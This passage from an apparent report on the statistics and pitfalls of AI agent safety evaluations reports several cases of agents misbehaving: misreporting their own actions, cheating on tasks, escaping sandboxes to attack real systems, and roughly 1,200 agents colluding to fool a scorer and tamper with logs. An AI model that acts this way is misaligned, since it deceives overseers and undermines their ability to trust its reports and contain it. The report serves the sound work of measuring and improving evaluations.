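Recognition can still help if the agent is reminded of the constraint at the right moment. The researchers replayed earlier harmful cases with a reminder that named the specific constraint, and it prevented 368 of 434 harmful executions. Neutral text had no meaningful effect. A sentence or two in the prompt can therefore change a live result a great deal, which is a good reason to publish the prompt.

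### Data leaks without an attacker

In the joint test by Korea and Singapore, Baek and colleagues tested whether agents leak sensitive data while doing ordinary office work, with no attacker involved. In one of the twelve scenarios, the agent schedules a meeting with another company and emails everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes from that meeting include an internal remark about whether to sue the other company. The agent has to send the remark to its own side and keep it out of the email to the other company.

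Each institute wrote six scenarios and ran all twelve in its own test software. Both used the same three large models, which the report calls A, B and C, and ran each scenario ten times per model, for a total of 360 runs per institute. A fourth model played the user and graded the runs against a list of yes-or-no questions about correctness and safety.

The table adds up the runs that met every correctness and safety criterion:

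| Model | Singapore's pipeline | Korea's pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| A | 22 of 116 (19.0%) | 21 of 120 (17.5%) |
| B | 55 of 115 (47.8%) | 40 of 120 (33.3%) |
| C | 24 of 112 (21.4%) | 27 of 120 (22.5%) |

Singapore's totals exclude 17 runs that reached the step limit. Most failures were partial, as the models met at least 80% of the applicable safety criteria in every combination of pipeline and scenario set. But a single leaked password or legal remark makes a run unsafe.

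Agents that did the task correctly still leaked information. In another scenario, a pushy customer with a delayed laptop order asks for the company's supplier names and prices, which the agent may not share. In Singapore's pipeline, models A and C met every correctness criterion in all 20 of their runs, but none of those runs was fully safe.

An agent may fail before it reaches the risky step. If it never sends an email, for example, it can't leak anything in it. Baek and colleagues marked the safety criteria for steps the agent didn't reach "not applicable", left them out of the safety percentage and reported how many there were. For model C on Korea's scenarios in Korea's pipeline, 67 of 350 safety criteria didn't apply, and the model met 227 of the other 283, or 80%. With all 350 criteria counted, its score would be 65% if it had failed all 67 and 84% if it had met them all.

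The grading model didn't always apply this rule as a person would. One task required an agent to summarise software issues and remove any sensitive data. The agent read only the titles, but the sensitive data was in the text of the issues. The grader marked this as safe handling, while the human reviewer said the task hadn't tested the agent's ability to remove the data. In a 10% sample of runs, the grader agreed with people on 95.6% of the criteria in one pipeline and 99.3% in the other, but small grading errors can matter when harm is rare.

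Some transcripts were misleading because the agent misreported its own actions. In a refund task, an agent wrote that it must not reveal a customer's internal risk flags, included them in a message to the customer, then reported that it hadn't revealed them. In a flight-booking task, an agent claimed to see a payment confirmation that its browser had never displayed, then put the unconfirmed flights in the user's calendar. Baek and colleagues conclude that evaluators should judge a run by the tool outputs and what the agent actually sent.

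The simulated user also made mistakes. When one agent said it couldn't find the flight reservation, the model playing the user invented a confirmation number and flight times, and the agent continued with those details. A run like this no longer tests the intended situation. Giving the simulated user more information about the scenario reduced the problem.

### What a live score describes

A live score describes a model in a particular harness, under a particular scoring rule. In REDAgentBench, one Qwen model carried out 1,162 harmful executions in Hermes, or 70% of the cases, and 1,014 in Codex, or 61%. The model and the cases were the same, so the harness must account for most of the gap. Vaughan's summary lists 1,001 harmful executions for OpenClaw and a rate of 66.6%, but 1,001 of 1,661 cases is 60.3%. One of the two numbers is wrong, so either OpenClaw or Codex could have had the lowest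 rate.

AgentHazard's results also varied by harness, and the Korea-Singapore test suggests that some measures vary more than others. For each model and set of scenarios, the share of fully safe runs differed by at most eight percentage points between the two pipelines. With 50 to 60 runs in each group, chance alone could explain a difference of that size. The share of fully correct runs differed by as much as 23 points, for model B on Singapore's scenarios. The two pipelines' results therefore matched more closely on which models leaked data than on which could complete the tasks correctly. Baek and colleagues more cautiously interpret the variation as a sign that such results are hard to reproduce.

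The scoring rule can have a still larger effect. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains as the time a person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. The time horizon measures capability, but the problem METR ran into applies equally to safety tests.

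GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. METR counts an agent as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
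| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The agent's behaviour is the same in every row. Counting an attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and nobody knows whether that is true. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

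Safety evaluators should count the cheating separately, because it is a result in itself. The detected rate was higher than for any public model METR had tested in its standard harness, though METR thinks such rates can depend on the prompts and the wording of the tasks. The branch test needs similar decisions about what to count. Suppose the agent deletes the colleague's branch, notices the mistake and restores it before the run ends. Evaluators would record a safe run if they checked only the final state, but harm if they checked every action. Either rule is defensible, but evaluators should choose one before they see the results.

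### When the test environment fails

Live tests rely on the sandbox to contain the agent, keep runs separate and produce an accurate record. Sandboxes failed at each of these tasks in incidents during 2026.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve finding a piece of secret information on a machine set up for the purpose. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside evaluator had left a connection open.

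Those runs can't be compared with runs in a sealed sandbox. The agent spent its effort on systems that the evaluators hadn't built, so whether it found the flag is weak evidence of its skill on the intended task. The runs are also unclear evidence of how willing the models are to cause harm, because the models had been told in the prompt that nothing was real. However, the false prompt doesn't fully explain their behaviour, since Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real and continued the attack each time.

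Six runs in 141,006 is 0.004%, but this is not the rate at which Claude leaves a sandbox, because a model in a properly sealed environment could not reach a real system this way, and Anthropic does not say how many runs had an open connection. The models also ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic puts on its generally available models.

OpenAI's incident in July did more damage to the measurements. During a cybersecurity evaluation, its models escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on a message board. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agents developed a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then worked together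 for days to make the scorer accept their cheats, and sometimes tried to tamper with logs as part of this work.

Evaluators normally treat repeated runs as independent evidence. If one agent finds a cheat and passes it to the others, 1,200 successes may amount to a single discovery, and the scores no longer measure the skill the test was designed for. If agents have tried to alter the logs, evaluators need another record before they can trust a transcript or correct the scores. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates unexpected communication between agents to May, so some earlier results may also have come from runs that weren't independent.

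Anthropic has since asked that, before a run begins, outside evaluators verify that the sandbox is sealed, test it for weaknesses and confirm that the task can be solved, because agents with an impossible task often look for a way around it. Anthropic also recommends stating limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"), which makes the result easier to interpret. An agent told that there is no internet may reasonably take a real website for part of the simulation, but an agent told not to use the internet is breaking an instruction if it visits one.

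### UK AISI's 122 runs

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 cybersecurity test runs, or about 8%. The test conditions were very different from those of an ordinary product, so the rate doesn't show how often Claude would do this in ordinary use.

UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so this wasn't a leak in the sandbox. As in Anthropic's incidents, the model was running without its cyber safeguards, including the classifiers. Evaluators turn these off to find out what the underlying model can do. Anthropic says its deployed safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents, but it bases this on its own judgment rather than on rerunning the tests with the safeguards on.

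The rate of harm also depends on the tasks. A cybersecurity test gives an agent something to attack and rewards persistence when the obvious routes fail. Most users don't ask for this, so an ordinary deployment would contain far fewer opportunities for this type of harm. A rate of 8% on such tasks can't be converted into a rate for office work or everyday programming.

The 8% result is still serious evidence about the unguarded model, and the test was fairly close to real conditions for some users. Anthropic gives certain partners access to Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards. The result matters more for a partner who runs that model on similar tasks with an open internet connection than for a customer using a safeguarded model.

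### Evaluation awareness

Even when a sandbox works perfectly, its results can be misleading if the agent recognises that it is being tested. The evidence on how often this happens is patchy. METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't give a rate. Baek and colleagues searched their transcripts for explicit signs that agents recognised the test. They found them rarely, and only in one of the twelve scenarios, a flight-booking task with a more complex interface than the others. These searches can only find awareness that a model puts into words, so they probably miss some.

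The usual concern is that a model will behave better when it suspects a test, so a live test will understate the harm the model would do in deployment. METR raises a related worry about future models. GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see, and a later model that shows much less of it may have improved or may have learned to avoid detection.

A sandbox test can also overstate harm, because an agent that thinks nothing is real may do things it would refuse to do to a real target. In one run from Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 wrote early on that its planned action would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and carried on. In a sealed sandbox, evaluators would have recorded the same attack and could have wrongly concluded that the model was willing to carry it out on a real target.

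In the flight-booking task, awareness had a third effect. One agent couldn't open the booking site, decided it was in a "demo/test environment" and made up a reservation. The agent didn't become more cautious or more reckless, but the run could no longer test how it would handle the user's passport and card details on a working site.

Evaluators therefore can't correct for an agent's awareness of being tested by adding a fixed margin to the harm rate. They need to keep the task the same, change the signs that the situation is a test, and see whether the agent behaves differently. Anthropic is doing this by rerunning the models from its incidents with targeted changes to the environment. It is also using interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal state, to investigate what the models believed about their surroundings when they acted.

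## Sample size, clean results and grader error

UK AISI's 10 unauthorised runs out of 122 come to 8.2%, but another 122 runs of the same model would probably give a different figure. A confidence interval describes how far the observed rate could be from the true one by chance. For *k* unsafe runs out of *n*, with an observed rate *p̂* = *k*/*n*, the textbook 95% interval is

*p̂* ± 1.96 × √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) / *n* )

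For UK AISI's result, this gives 3.3% to 13.1%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) and assumes that *p̂* would follow a bell curve if evaluators repeated the whole test many times, which is a poor approximation for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) uses simulated data to show how unreliable these intervals are with fewer than a few hundred data points. The problem is clearest when every run is safe, because the formula then gives 0% ± 0%, even after three runs.

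The Wilson interval is a standard alternative for small samples. With *z* = 1.96, it is

( *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The interval for UK AISI's result is 4.5% to 14.4%. Offline scores need intervals too. DeAction caught 27 of OSGuard's 128 unsafe actions, which is a recall of 21%, with an interval of 15% to 29%.

### The rule of three

If the true rate of harm is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

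(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. Thirty clean runs are consistent with a harm rate of up to about 10%, and 300 clean runs with a rate of up to about 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts that ask for harmful output. No failures in 520 gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174. Evaluators would need about 3,000 clean trials to lower the bound to one in 1,000.

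The rule works for any count of zero. Llama-Guard-3-8B raised no false alarms on ATBench's 250 safe trajectories, but its false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.2%.

### Ten runs of 30 scenarios are not 300 trials

Suppose evaluators write 30 scenarios like the branch clean-up, run an agent ten times in each and find harm in 30 of the 300 runs. An erratic agent that causes harm 10% of the time in every scenario could produce this result, and so could a consistent agent that always causes harm in three scenarios and never in the other 27. For the consistent agent, nine of the ten runs in each scenario add no information, so the evaluators have 30 trials instead of 300.

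Most agents fall somewhere between the two. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures where. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines it as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks, so it is 0 for the erratic agent and 1 for the consistent one. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show how the two sources of variance affect an average. For *M* scenarios with *N* runs each,

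Var(average) = *τ*²/*M* + E[*ρ*(1 − *ρ*)] / (*MN*)

Here *ρ* is the agent's probability of harm in one scenario, and *τ*² is how much that probability varies across scenarios. Extra runs increase *N* and shrink the second term, but evaluators can shrink the first term only by adding scenarios.

The same formula gives an effective number of independent runs, *MN* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × ICC). In a pilot for a benchmark of office agents, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *ClawsBench*, estimated an ICC of 0.48. With that value, the designs compare as follows:

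| Design | Total runs | Effective independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 scenarios, 1 run each | 30 | 30 |
| 30 scenarios, 3 runs each | 90 | 46 |
| 30 scenarios, 10 runs each | 300 | 56 |
| 30 scenarios, 100 runs each | 3,000 | 62 |
| 300 scenarios, 1 run each | 300 | 300 |

If the 300 runs were independent, a harm rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about ±3.4 percentage points, but the correct margin is about ±7.8 points. The Korea-Singapore test had only twelve scenarios. If its ICC was similar, the 120 runs behind each percentage gave about as much information as 23 independent runs, and Model B's 33% in Korea's pipeline would have a margin of about ±19 points.

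That margin applies when the scenarios stand for a larger population of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu distinguish this from estimating the agent's average on the scenarios tested, where enough repeated runs can make the uncertainty arbitrarily small. A developer who reruns a fixed set after each change to a guardrail may need only that average. A claim about future users concerns the larger population, and it also assumes that the scenarios are independent draws from it. Evaluators usually choose scenarios because they contain a hazard, so the mix may not represent that population, and more runs can't correct this.

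Repeats are still useful, because a single run of an agent is noisy. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-Bench-Verified, a software repair benchmark. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run chosen. Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation. Small differences early in a trajectory led the agent to different strategies. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) removed the differences between tasks and still found an intraclass correlation (ICC) of only 39%, so about 60% of the remaining variance was between repeats of the same set-up.

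Evaluators can get an interval that respects the scenarios by resampling, a method called the cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw 30 scenarios at random from the 30, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all ten runs of each scenario drawn, and calculate the unsafe rate.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting rates as the interval.

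Li and colleagues resample whole tasks in this way for their unsafe-action rates, which come from 24 safety tasks with five runs each. The method fails when no run is unsafe, because every resample then gives a rate of zero. A cautious evaluator can instead apply the rule of three to the number of scenarios. If none of the 30 scenarios produced harm in any of its ten runs, the upper bound is about 10%. Applying the rule to all 300 runs would give a bound of 1%, which would be correct only for the erratic agent.

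The numerator and denominator of a reported rate also have to use the same unit. Kaur cites the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced at least one harmful response. This gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce a harmful response. Users receive individual responses, though, and the card doesn't include enough information to calculate what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

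### Comparing the same tasks with and without a guardrail

Evaluators can measure a guardrail's effect by running each task twice, once with the guardrail and once without, and comparing the results task by task. Some tasks are dangerous for almost any agent and others for almost none, and pairing the runs removes this variation from the comparison.

Take 100 independent tasks, with harm in 20 unguarded runs and 10 guarded ones:

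| | Harm with guardrail | No harm with guardrail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm without guardrail | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| No harm without guardrail | 1 | 79 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The tasks with the same result both times say nothing about the difference. Only the 12 where the result changed matter, and 11 of those favour the guardrail. If the guardrail had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.6% of the time (this is McNemar's test). With *b* = 11 and *c* = 1, the standard error of the difference is

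√( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n* ) / *n*

The guardrail therefore reduced harm by 10 percentage points, ±6.5. Treating the runs as two unrelated samples would give ±9.8.

This interval depends on the overlap between the two sets of harmful tasks as well as on the totals. If the 20 harmful tasks without the guardrail and the 10 with it had no overlap, *b* would be 20 and *c* would be 10. The reduction would still be 10 points, but the margin would be ±10.6, and the result could easily be chance. A report that gives only the two rates therefore leaves out the most informative counts, *b* and *c*. OSGuard's 45 desktop tasks allow this kind of paired comparison.

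The single task that became harmful with the guardrail on may reflect variation between runs, or the agent may have responded to a refusal by trying something worse. Running each task several times with and without the guardrail can help distinguish these explanations. Evaluators can then calculate the difference between the guarded and unguarded harm rates for each task, and resample the tasks to estimate uncertainty, keeping each task's guarded and unguarded runs together. They should compare safe successes in the same way.

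Detecting a small difference requires a large sample. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% (80% power) requires about 3,700 prompts in each of two separate groups. Testing the same prompts under both conditions (pairing) can reduce that number, but when harm is rare, few results will switch between harmful and harmless.

### How much a clean result is worth

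The rule of three gives the highest rate that fits a clean result. Kaur, in a single-author paper, asks how far the same result should move someone who is undecided between two particular rates. Under the risky hypothesis, harm occurs at rate *p*. Under the acceptable hypothesis, it occurs at a lower rate *rp*, so *r* = 0.5 means half as much harm. The likelihood ratio compares how probable *n* clean trials are under each:

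Λ = [ (1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*) ]ⁿ

Multiplying the prior odds of the risky hypothesis by Λ gives the new odds. To make Λ as small as some target *τ*, evaluators need

*n* ≥ ln *τ* / ln[ (1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*) ] ≈ −ln *τ* / ( *p*(1 − *r*) )

Suppose the rates are 1% and 0.5%, and the target is a tenfold change in the odds, so *τ* = 0.1. A system that causes harm on 1% of prompts has about a 1% chance of causing none in 458 prompts. At 0.5%, the chance is about 10%. A clean result is therefore about ten times as likely at the lower rate, so 458 clean prompts are enough to meet the target. Someone who started with even odds would now think the lower rate 91% likely. The result would not show that the system is harmless, because both hypotheses assume that it sometimes causes harm.

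The required number grows quickly as harm becomes rarer. Kaur gives these figures for *r* = 0.5:

| Harm rate under the risky hypothesis | Clean trials for a tenfold change | Clean trials for a hundredfold change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The target *τ* depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds are even, a clean result has to raise the odds that the system is safe a hundredfold before release makes sense.

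Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can change the odds within a given budget. For a budget of *N* trials, the rarest harm for which a clean result can reach the target is

*p*min ≈ −ln *τ* / ( *N*(1 − *r*) )

With 100,000 prompts and a tenfold target, the boundary is about one in 22,000. Live tests are much smaller, and with 1,000 independent scenarios the boundary is about one in 217, so a clean result would be weak evidence about any rarer harm. Kaur argues that for harms below the boundary, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

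Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure. With 520 prompts and a choice between rates of 1% and 0.5%, both results favour the lower rate, and the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence. Evaluators would expect about five harmful outputs at 1% and two or three at 0.5%, so finding only one is a fairly good sign. With this many prompts, a single failure counts against the system only if the higher rate is below about 0.27%, and it becomes stronger evidence than a clean result below about 0.13%. Someone who wants to know whether an agent can delete a colleague's branch at all should give one reproduced deletion much more weight than any number of clean runs.

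### Why attack success is the wrong measure of a test

The harm rate in a test depends on how hard the evaluators try to cause harm as well as on the agent. Kaur therefore replaces the two rates with *q*₁, the chance that a test procedure produces harm in an unsafe system, and *q*₀, the chance that it does so in an acceptable one. Each clean trial then multiplies the odds of the unsafe system by (1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀). Kaur's examples are illustrative, not measured:

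| Harm in an unsafe system (*q*₁) | Harm in an acceptable system (*q*₀) | Effect of one clean trial on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | × 0.9995 |
| 90% | 10% | × 0.11 |
| 90% | 85% | × 0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | none |

The last three procedures have the same attack success rate against an unsafe system, but their clean results provide very different amounts of evidence. An attack that defeats almost every system can't distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones. One clean trial of the 90%-and-10% procedure provides about as much evidence as 4,400 prompts from the procedure in the top row, so making a test better at distinguishing them usually helps more than adding trials.

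Attack success rates such as REDAgentBench's 65.69% show that attacks often work. To judge how strongly withstanding those attacks indicates that an agent is safe, evaluators also need the rate for an agent everyone accepts as safe. They can estimate *q*₁ with a positive control, a system known to have the problem. In the branch test, they could instruct an agent to delete every remote branch and check that the test records the harm. Estimating *q*₀ is harder because evaluators must agree on what an acceptable agent is. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for *q*₀, which gives a cautious estimate of the test's value.

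### Applying the formula to agent runs

The 458 figure assumes independent trials, but repeated runs of one scenario are not independent, so evaluators who don't want to estimate the ICC need 458 separate scenarios. REDAgentBench has 1,661 cases, but the Korea-Singapore test has 12 scenarios, ClawsBench 24 safety tasks and OSGuard 45 desktop tasks. Even if all 45 OSGuard tasks were independent, a clean result would change the odds tenfold only when comparing a failure rate of about 9.5% with one half as high.

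Runs can also depend on each other in less obvious ways, as when OpenAI's agents shared a message board. Kaur gives the example of an expert attacker who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each one based on the previous reply. The hundred prompts are one trial, and counting them as a hundred trials would make a clean result look far stronger than it is.

The formula also assumes a fixed scoring rule, under which *p* is the rate of harm the grader records. A grader that misses 15% of harmful runs turns a true rate of 1% into 0.85%, which raises the number of trials needed from 458 to 539. False alarms are more disruptive, because a grader that wrongly flags 5% of harmless runs would flag about 23 of 458, and evaluators would almost never see a clean result. They have to check each flag by hand before they can use the formula, and this check won't find the harmful runs that the grader missed.

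The choice of hypotheses matters just as much. If the acceptable rate is 0.1% instead of 0.5%, the same tenfold change takes only 255 clean trials. At 0.9%, it takes 2,281. Evaluators who pick the pair after seeing the result can make almost any clean run look decisive, so they should choose it beforehand and state it in the report.

Even when these assumptions hold, the result applies only to situations like those in the test. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries, and found the benchmark prompts over three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This makes a clean result weak evidence about ordinary use, though it doesn't show that the benchmarks differ from real attacks, for which Kaur had no data. An agent that recognises the test may also behave differently from the positive control, which would make *q*₁ too high and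 the clean result look more valuable than it is.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

The intervals so far treat the grader's verdicts as correct. Let the grader's sensitivity, Se, be the share of unsafe runs that it flags, which is its recall. Let its specificity, Sp, be the share of safe runs that it passes. If the true unsafe rate is *p*, the grader will flag

observed = Se × *p* + (1 − Sp)(1 − *p*)

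Solving for *p* gives the corrected rate:

*p* = (observed + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, and it flags 30 of 300 runs, or 10%. The corrected rate of unsafe runs is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.80 = 6.25%. This means the grader flagged about 16 unsafe runs and 14 safe ones, and missed about three unsafe ones.

If the grader flags only 4% of runs, the formula gives −1.25%, an impossible rate. The estimate is negative because this grader would flag about 5% of runs even if all of them were safe. An observed 4% is therefore no evidence that the true rate is above zero, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero.

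Grader error can bias the observed rate upward or downward. With these values, the observed rate matches the true rate only when 25% of runs are unsafe. It is too high when the true rate is below 25%, because false alarms outnumber misses, and too low when the true rate is above 25%.

The correction dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model graders and add a confidence interval. People label a calibration set, from which evaluators estimate Se and Sp, so the interval has to include the uncertainty in those estimates too. With *m*ᵤ unsafe and *m*ₛ safe transcripts in the calibration set, the approximate variance of the corrected rate is

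[ obs(1 − obs)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*ₛ + *p*² Se(1 − Se)/*m*ᵤ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

If Se and Sp were known exactly, the 6.25% would have an interval of about 2.0% to 10.5%. If they are estimated from 100 unsafe and 100 safe transcripts, the interval runs from below zero to 12.8%, so 30 flagged runs in 300 would not be enough to show that the agent had caused any harm.

Most of the added uncertainty comes from Sp, because most runs are safe and a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate affects all of them. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing the labelling work, which here gives about five safe transcripts for each unsafe one. Splitting the same 200 labels into 168 safe and 32 unsafe gives an interval of about 0.4% to 12.1%.

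It may be better to make this estimate without the model grader. If people labelled a random 200 of the 300 runs and found the same rate, the interval would be about 2.9% to 9.6%. Lee and colleagues calculate when a corrected grader with unlimited runs does better than using the same number of human labels on the runs themselves. If the calibration set has the natural mix of runs, a grader with Se and Sp both at 95% does better only when the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. With both at 99%, the lower limit is about 1%. Safety evaluators often measure rates below these limits, so a fairly good grader can still be worse than a modest amount of human labelling.

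### Calibrating on the right transcripts

The correction assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on the calibration transcripts and on the runs it grades. Se measured on agents that openly agree to a harmful request would be too high for agents that silently make the tool calls. OpenAgentSafety found that graders often miss these silent cases.

Correcting two systems' scores with the same Se and Sp can make a comparison between them less accurate. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had model graders mark two language models' answers to multiple-choice biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one grader's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same Se and Sp put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The grader was much less reliable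 on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's, and the correction magnifies this mismatch by dividing it by Se + Sp − 1, which is small for a poor grader.

These were exam answers, but the same thing can happen when evaluators compare guarded and unguarded runs. A guarded transcript may contain refusals, apologies and revised plans, which could make a harmful run look careful. Suppose 20% of runs are harmful with or without the guardrail, and Sp is 0.95 in both cases, but Se falls from 0.85 on unguarded runs to 0.60 on guarded ones. The grader flags 21% of the unguarded runs and 16% of the guarded ones. Correcting both with Se = 0.85 gives 20% and 13.75%. The correction increases the guardrail's apparent benefit from 5 points to 6.25, even though the guardrail had no effect.

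Fiedler therefore recommends measuring sensitivity and specificity separately for each system and reporting both with their intervals. When reliability differs between systems or is low for either, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than choosing the estimator that gives the most favourable result.

Fiedler got better results from PPI++, which starts from the human-labelled rate for each system and adjusts it using the grader's verdicts. When the grader is poor, PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels. But most of its intervals for the biology comparison were too high to include the true difference. Lee and colleagues object that such methods become biased if harm is more common in the calibration set than in the test. Evaluators can avoid that problem by drawing the calibration transcripts at random from the runs they want to grade, separately for guarded and unguarded runs. However,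 a random sample contains few unsafe runs when harm is rare, so it gives a poor estimate of Se.

### Agreement between graders

All of these corrections need a human reference. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 (47%) reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. The survey used a deliberate selection of papers, so 47% isn't an estimate for the whole field. Caban's broader claim, that about 80% of the papers used unsuitable or incomplete measures or none at all, is less secure because Caban and three model raters often disagreed about which papers belonged in that group.

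Allowing for chance matters because two graders who each flag a random 5% of runs will agree on about 90% of them. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two graders, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 0 for the random graders and 1 for perfect agreement. Caban cites one study of agents that use tools in which two people agreed with each other at κ = 0.835. A single GPT-4o-mini grader reached 0.567 against the human labels, while a panel of three models reached 0.432, so adding graders doesn't guarantee a better verdict. A check for matching text reached 0.049, barely better than chance.

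Caban proposes a minimum agreement of 0.70 for safety scores and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system is released. Those thresholds are hard to apply to rare harms because kappa depends on the base rate. Against the true labels, the grader with Se = 0.85 and Sp = 0.95 has a kappa of 0.80 when half the runs are unsafe, 0.63 when 6.25% are and 0.24 when 1% are. The same grader would meet the release threshold on a balanced set but miss both thresholds at the lower, more realistic rates. The correction formula uses Se and Sp rather than kappa, so a report should give Se and Sp even if it also gives kappa.

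Caban also argues that errors compound across an evaluation, and proposes *V*₁ × *V*₂ × *V*₃ as an upper limit on overall validity. *V*₁ is how well the tasks represent what the test claims to measure, *V*₂ is how closely simulated users match real ones, and *V*₃ is how well the grader agrees with a human reference. With values of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, the limit is 0.42, although none of the three values is very low.

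Caban presents this as a heuristic, not a theorem, and it is best used as a reminder to check every stage. The three numbers measure different things, so their product has no clear unit. Errors can also cancel, as the grader's misses and false alarms do at a true rate of 25%. Caban couldn't calculate the product for any of the five benchmark configurations in the paper. Three of the four benchmarks use fixed checks, which have no second grader for comparison and give the same result every time, even when it is wrong.

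### When the guardrail and the grader share a model

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 harmful deletions and a guardrail blocks 850 of them. A grader with a sensitivity of 85%, whose errors are independent of the guardrail's, would flag about 128 of the 150 that got through. If the same model did both jobs with the same prompt and evidence, it could miss all 150, and the report would show that no harmful deletions got through.

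Real cases probably fall in between, since a grader usually has a different prompt and can read what happened after the action. If it caught 40% of the deletions that the guardrail missed, it would flag 60. Dividing by the overall sensitivity of 0.85 would raise the estimate only to 71, less than half the true number. The correction needs the grader's sensitivity to harmful actions that the guardrail allowed, which are likely to be the hardest for a similar model to recognise.

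Caban recommends using graders from at least two companies' model families and reporting how often they agree. This should help, but different models may still fail on the same cases, and so may one model given different evidence. Setia and colleagues used the same model for their transcript judge and their state judge. Both judges missed the same 18 of the 127 harmful runs, compared with about 11 expected if their misses had been unrelated. The shared model may explain the difference, or some harms may leave little evidence anywhere.

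Fixed state checks avoid the problem of a shared model. For harms that those checks don't cover, people need to read a random sample of the runs that both the guardrail and the grader passed. If they read 100 runs and all are safe, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of about 3% for the share of harmful runs among the rest.

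## Guardrails tested both offline and live

In OSGuard's offline test of four guardrails on 324 labelled actions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, labelling 79.9% of the actions correctly. It is a general model from Google that Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan prompted to act as a guardrail. GPT 5.1 came second with 63.3%. DeAction came last with 58%, although it had reached 84% on its developers' own benchmark.

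Gemini also led on macro-F1, at 0.80. F1 combines a label's precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) into a single number, 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). Macro-F1 is the average F1 over the three labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

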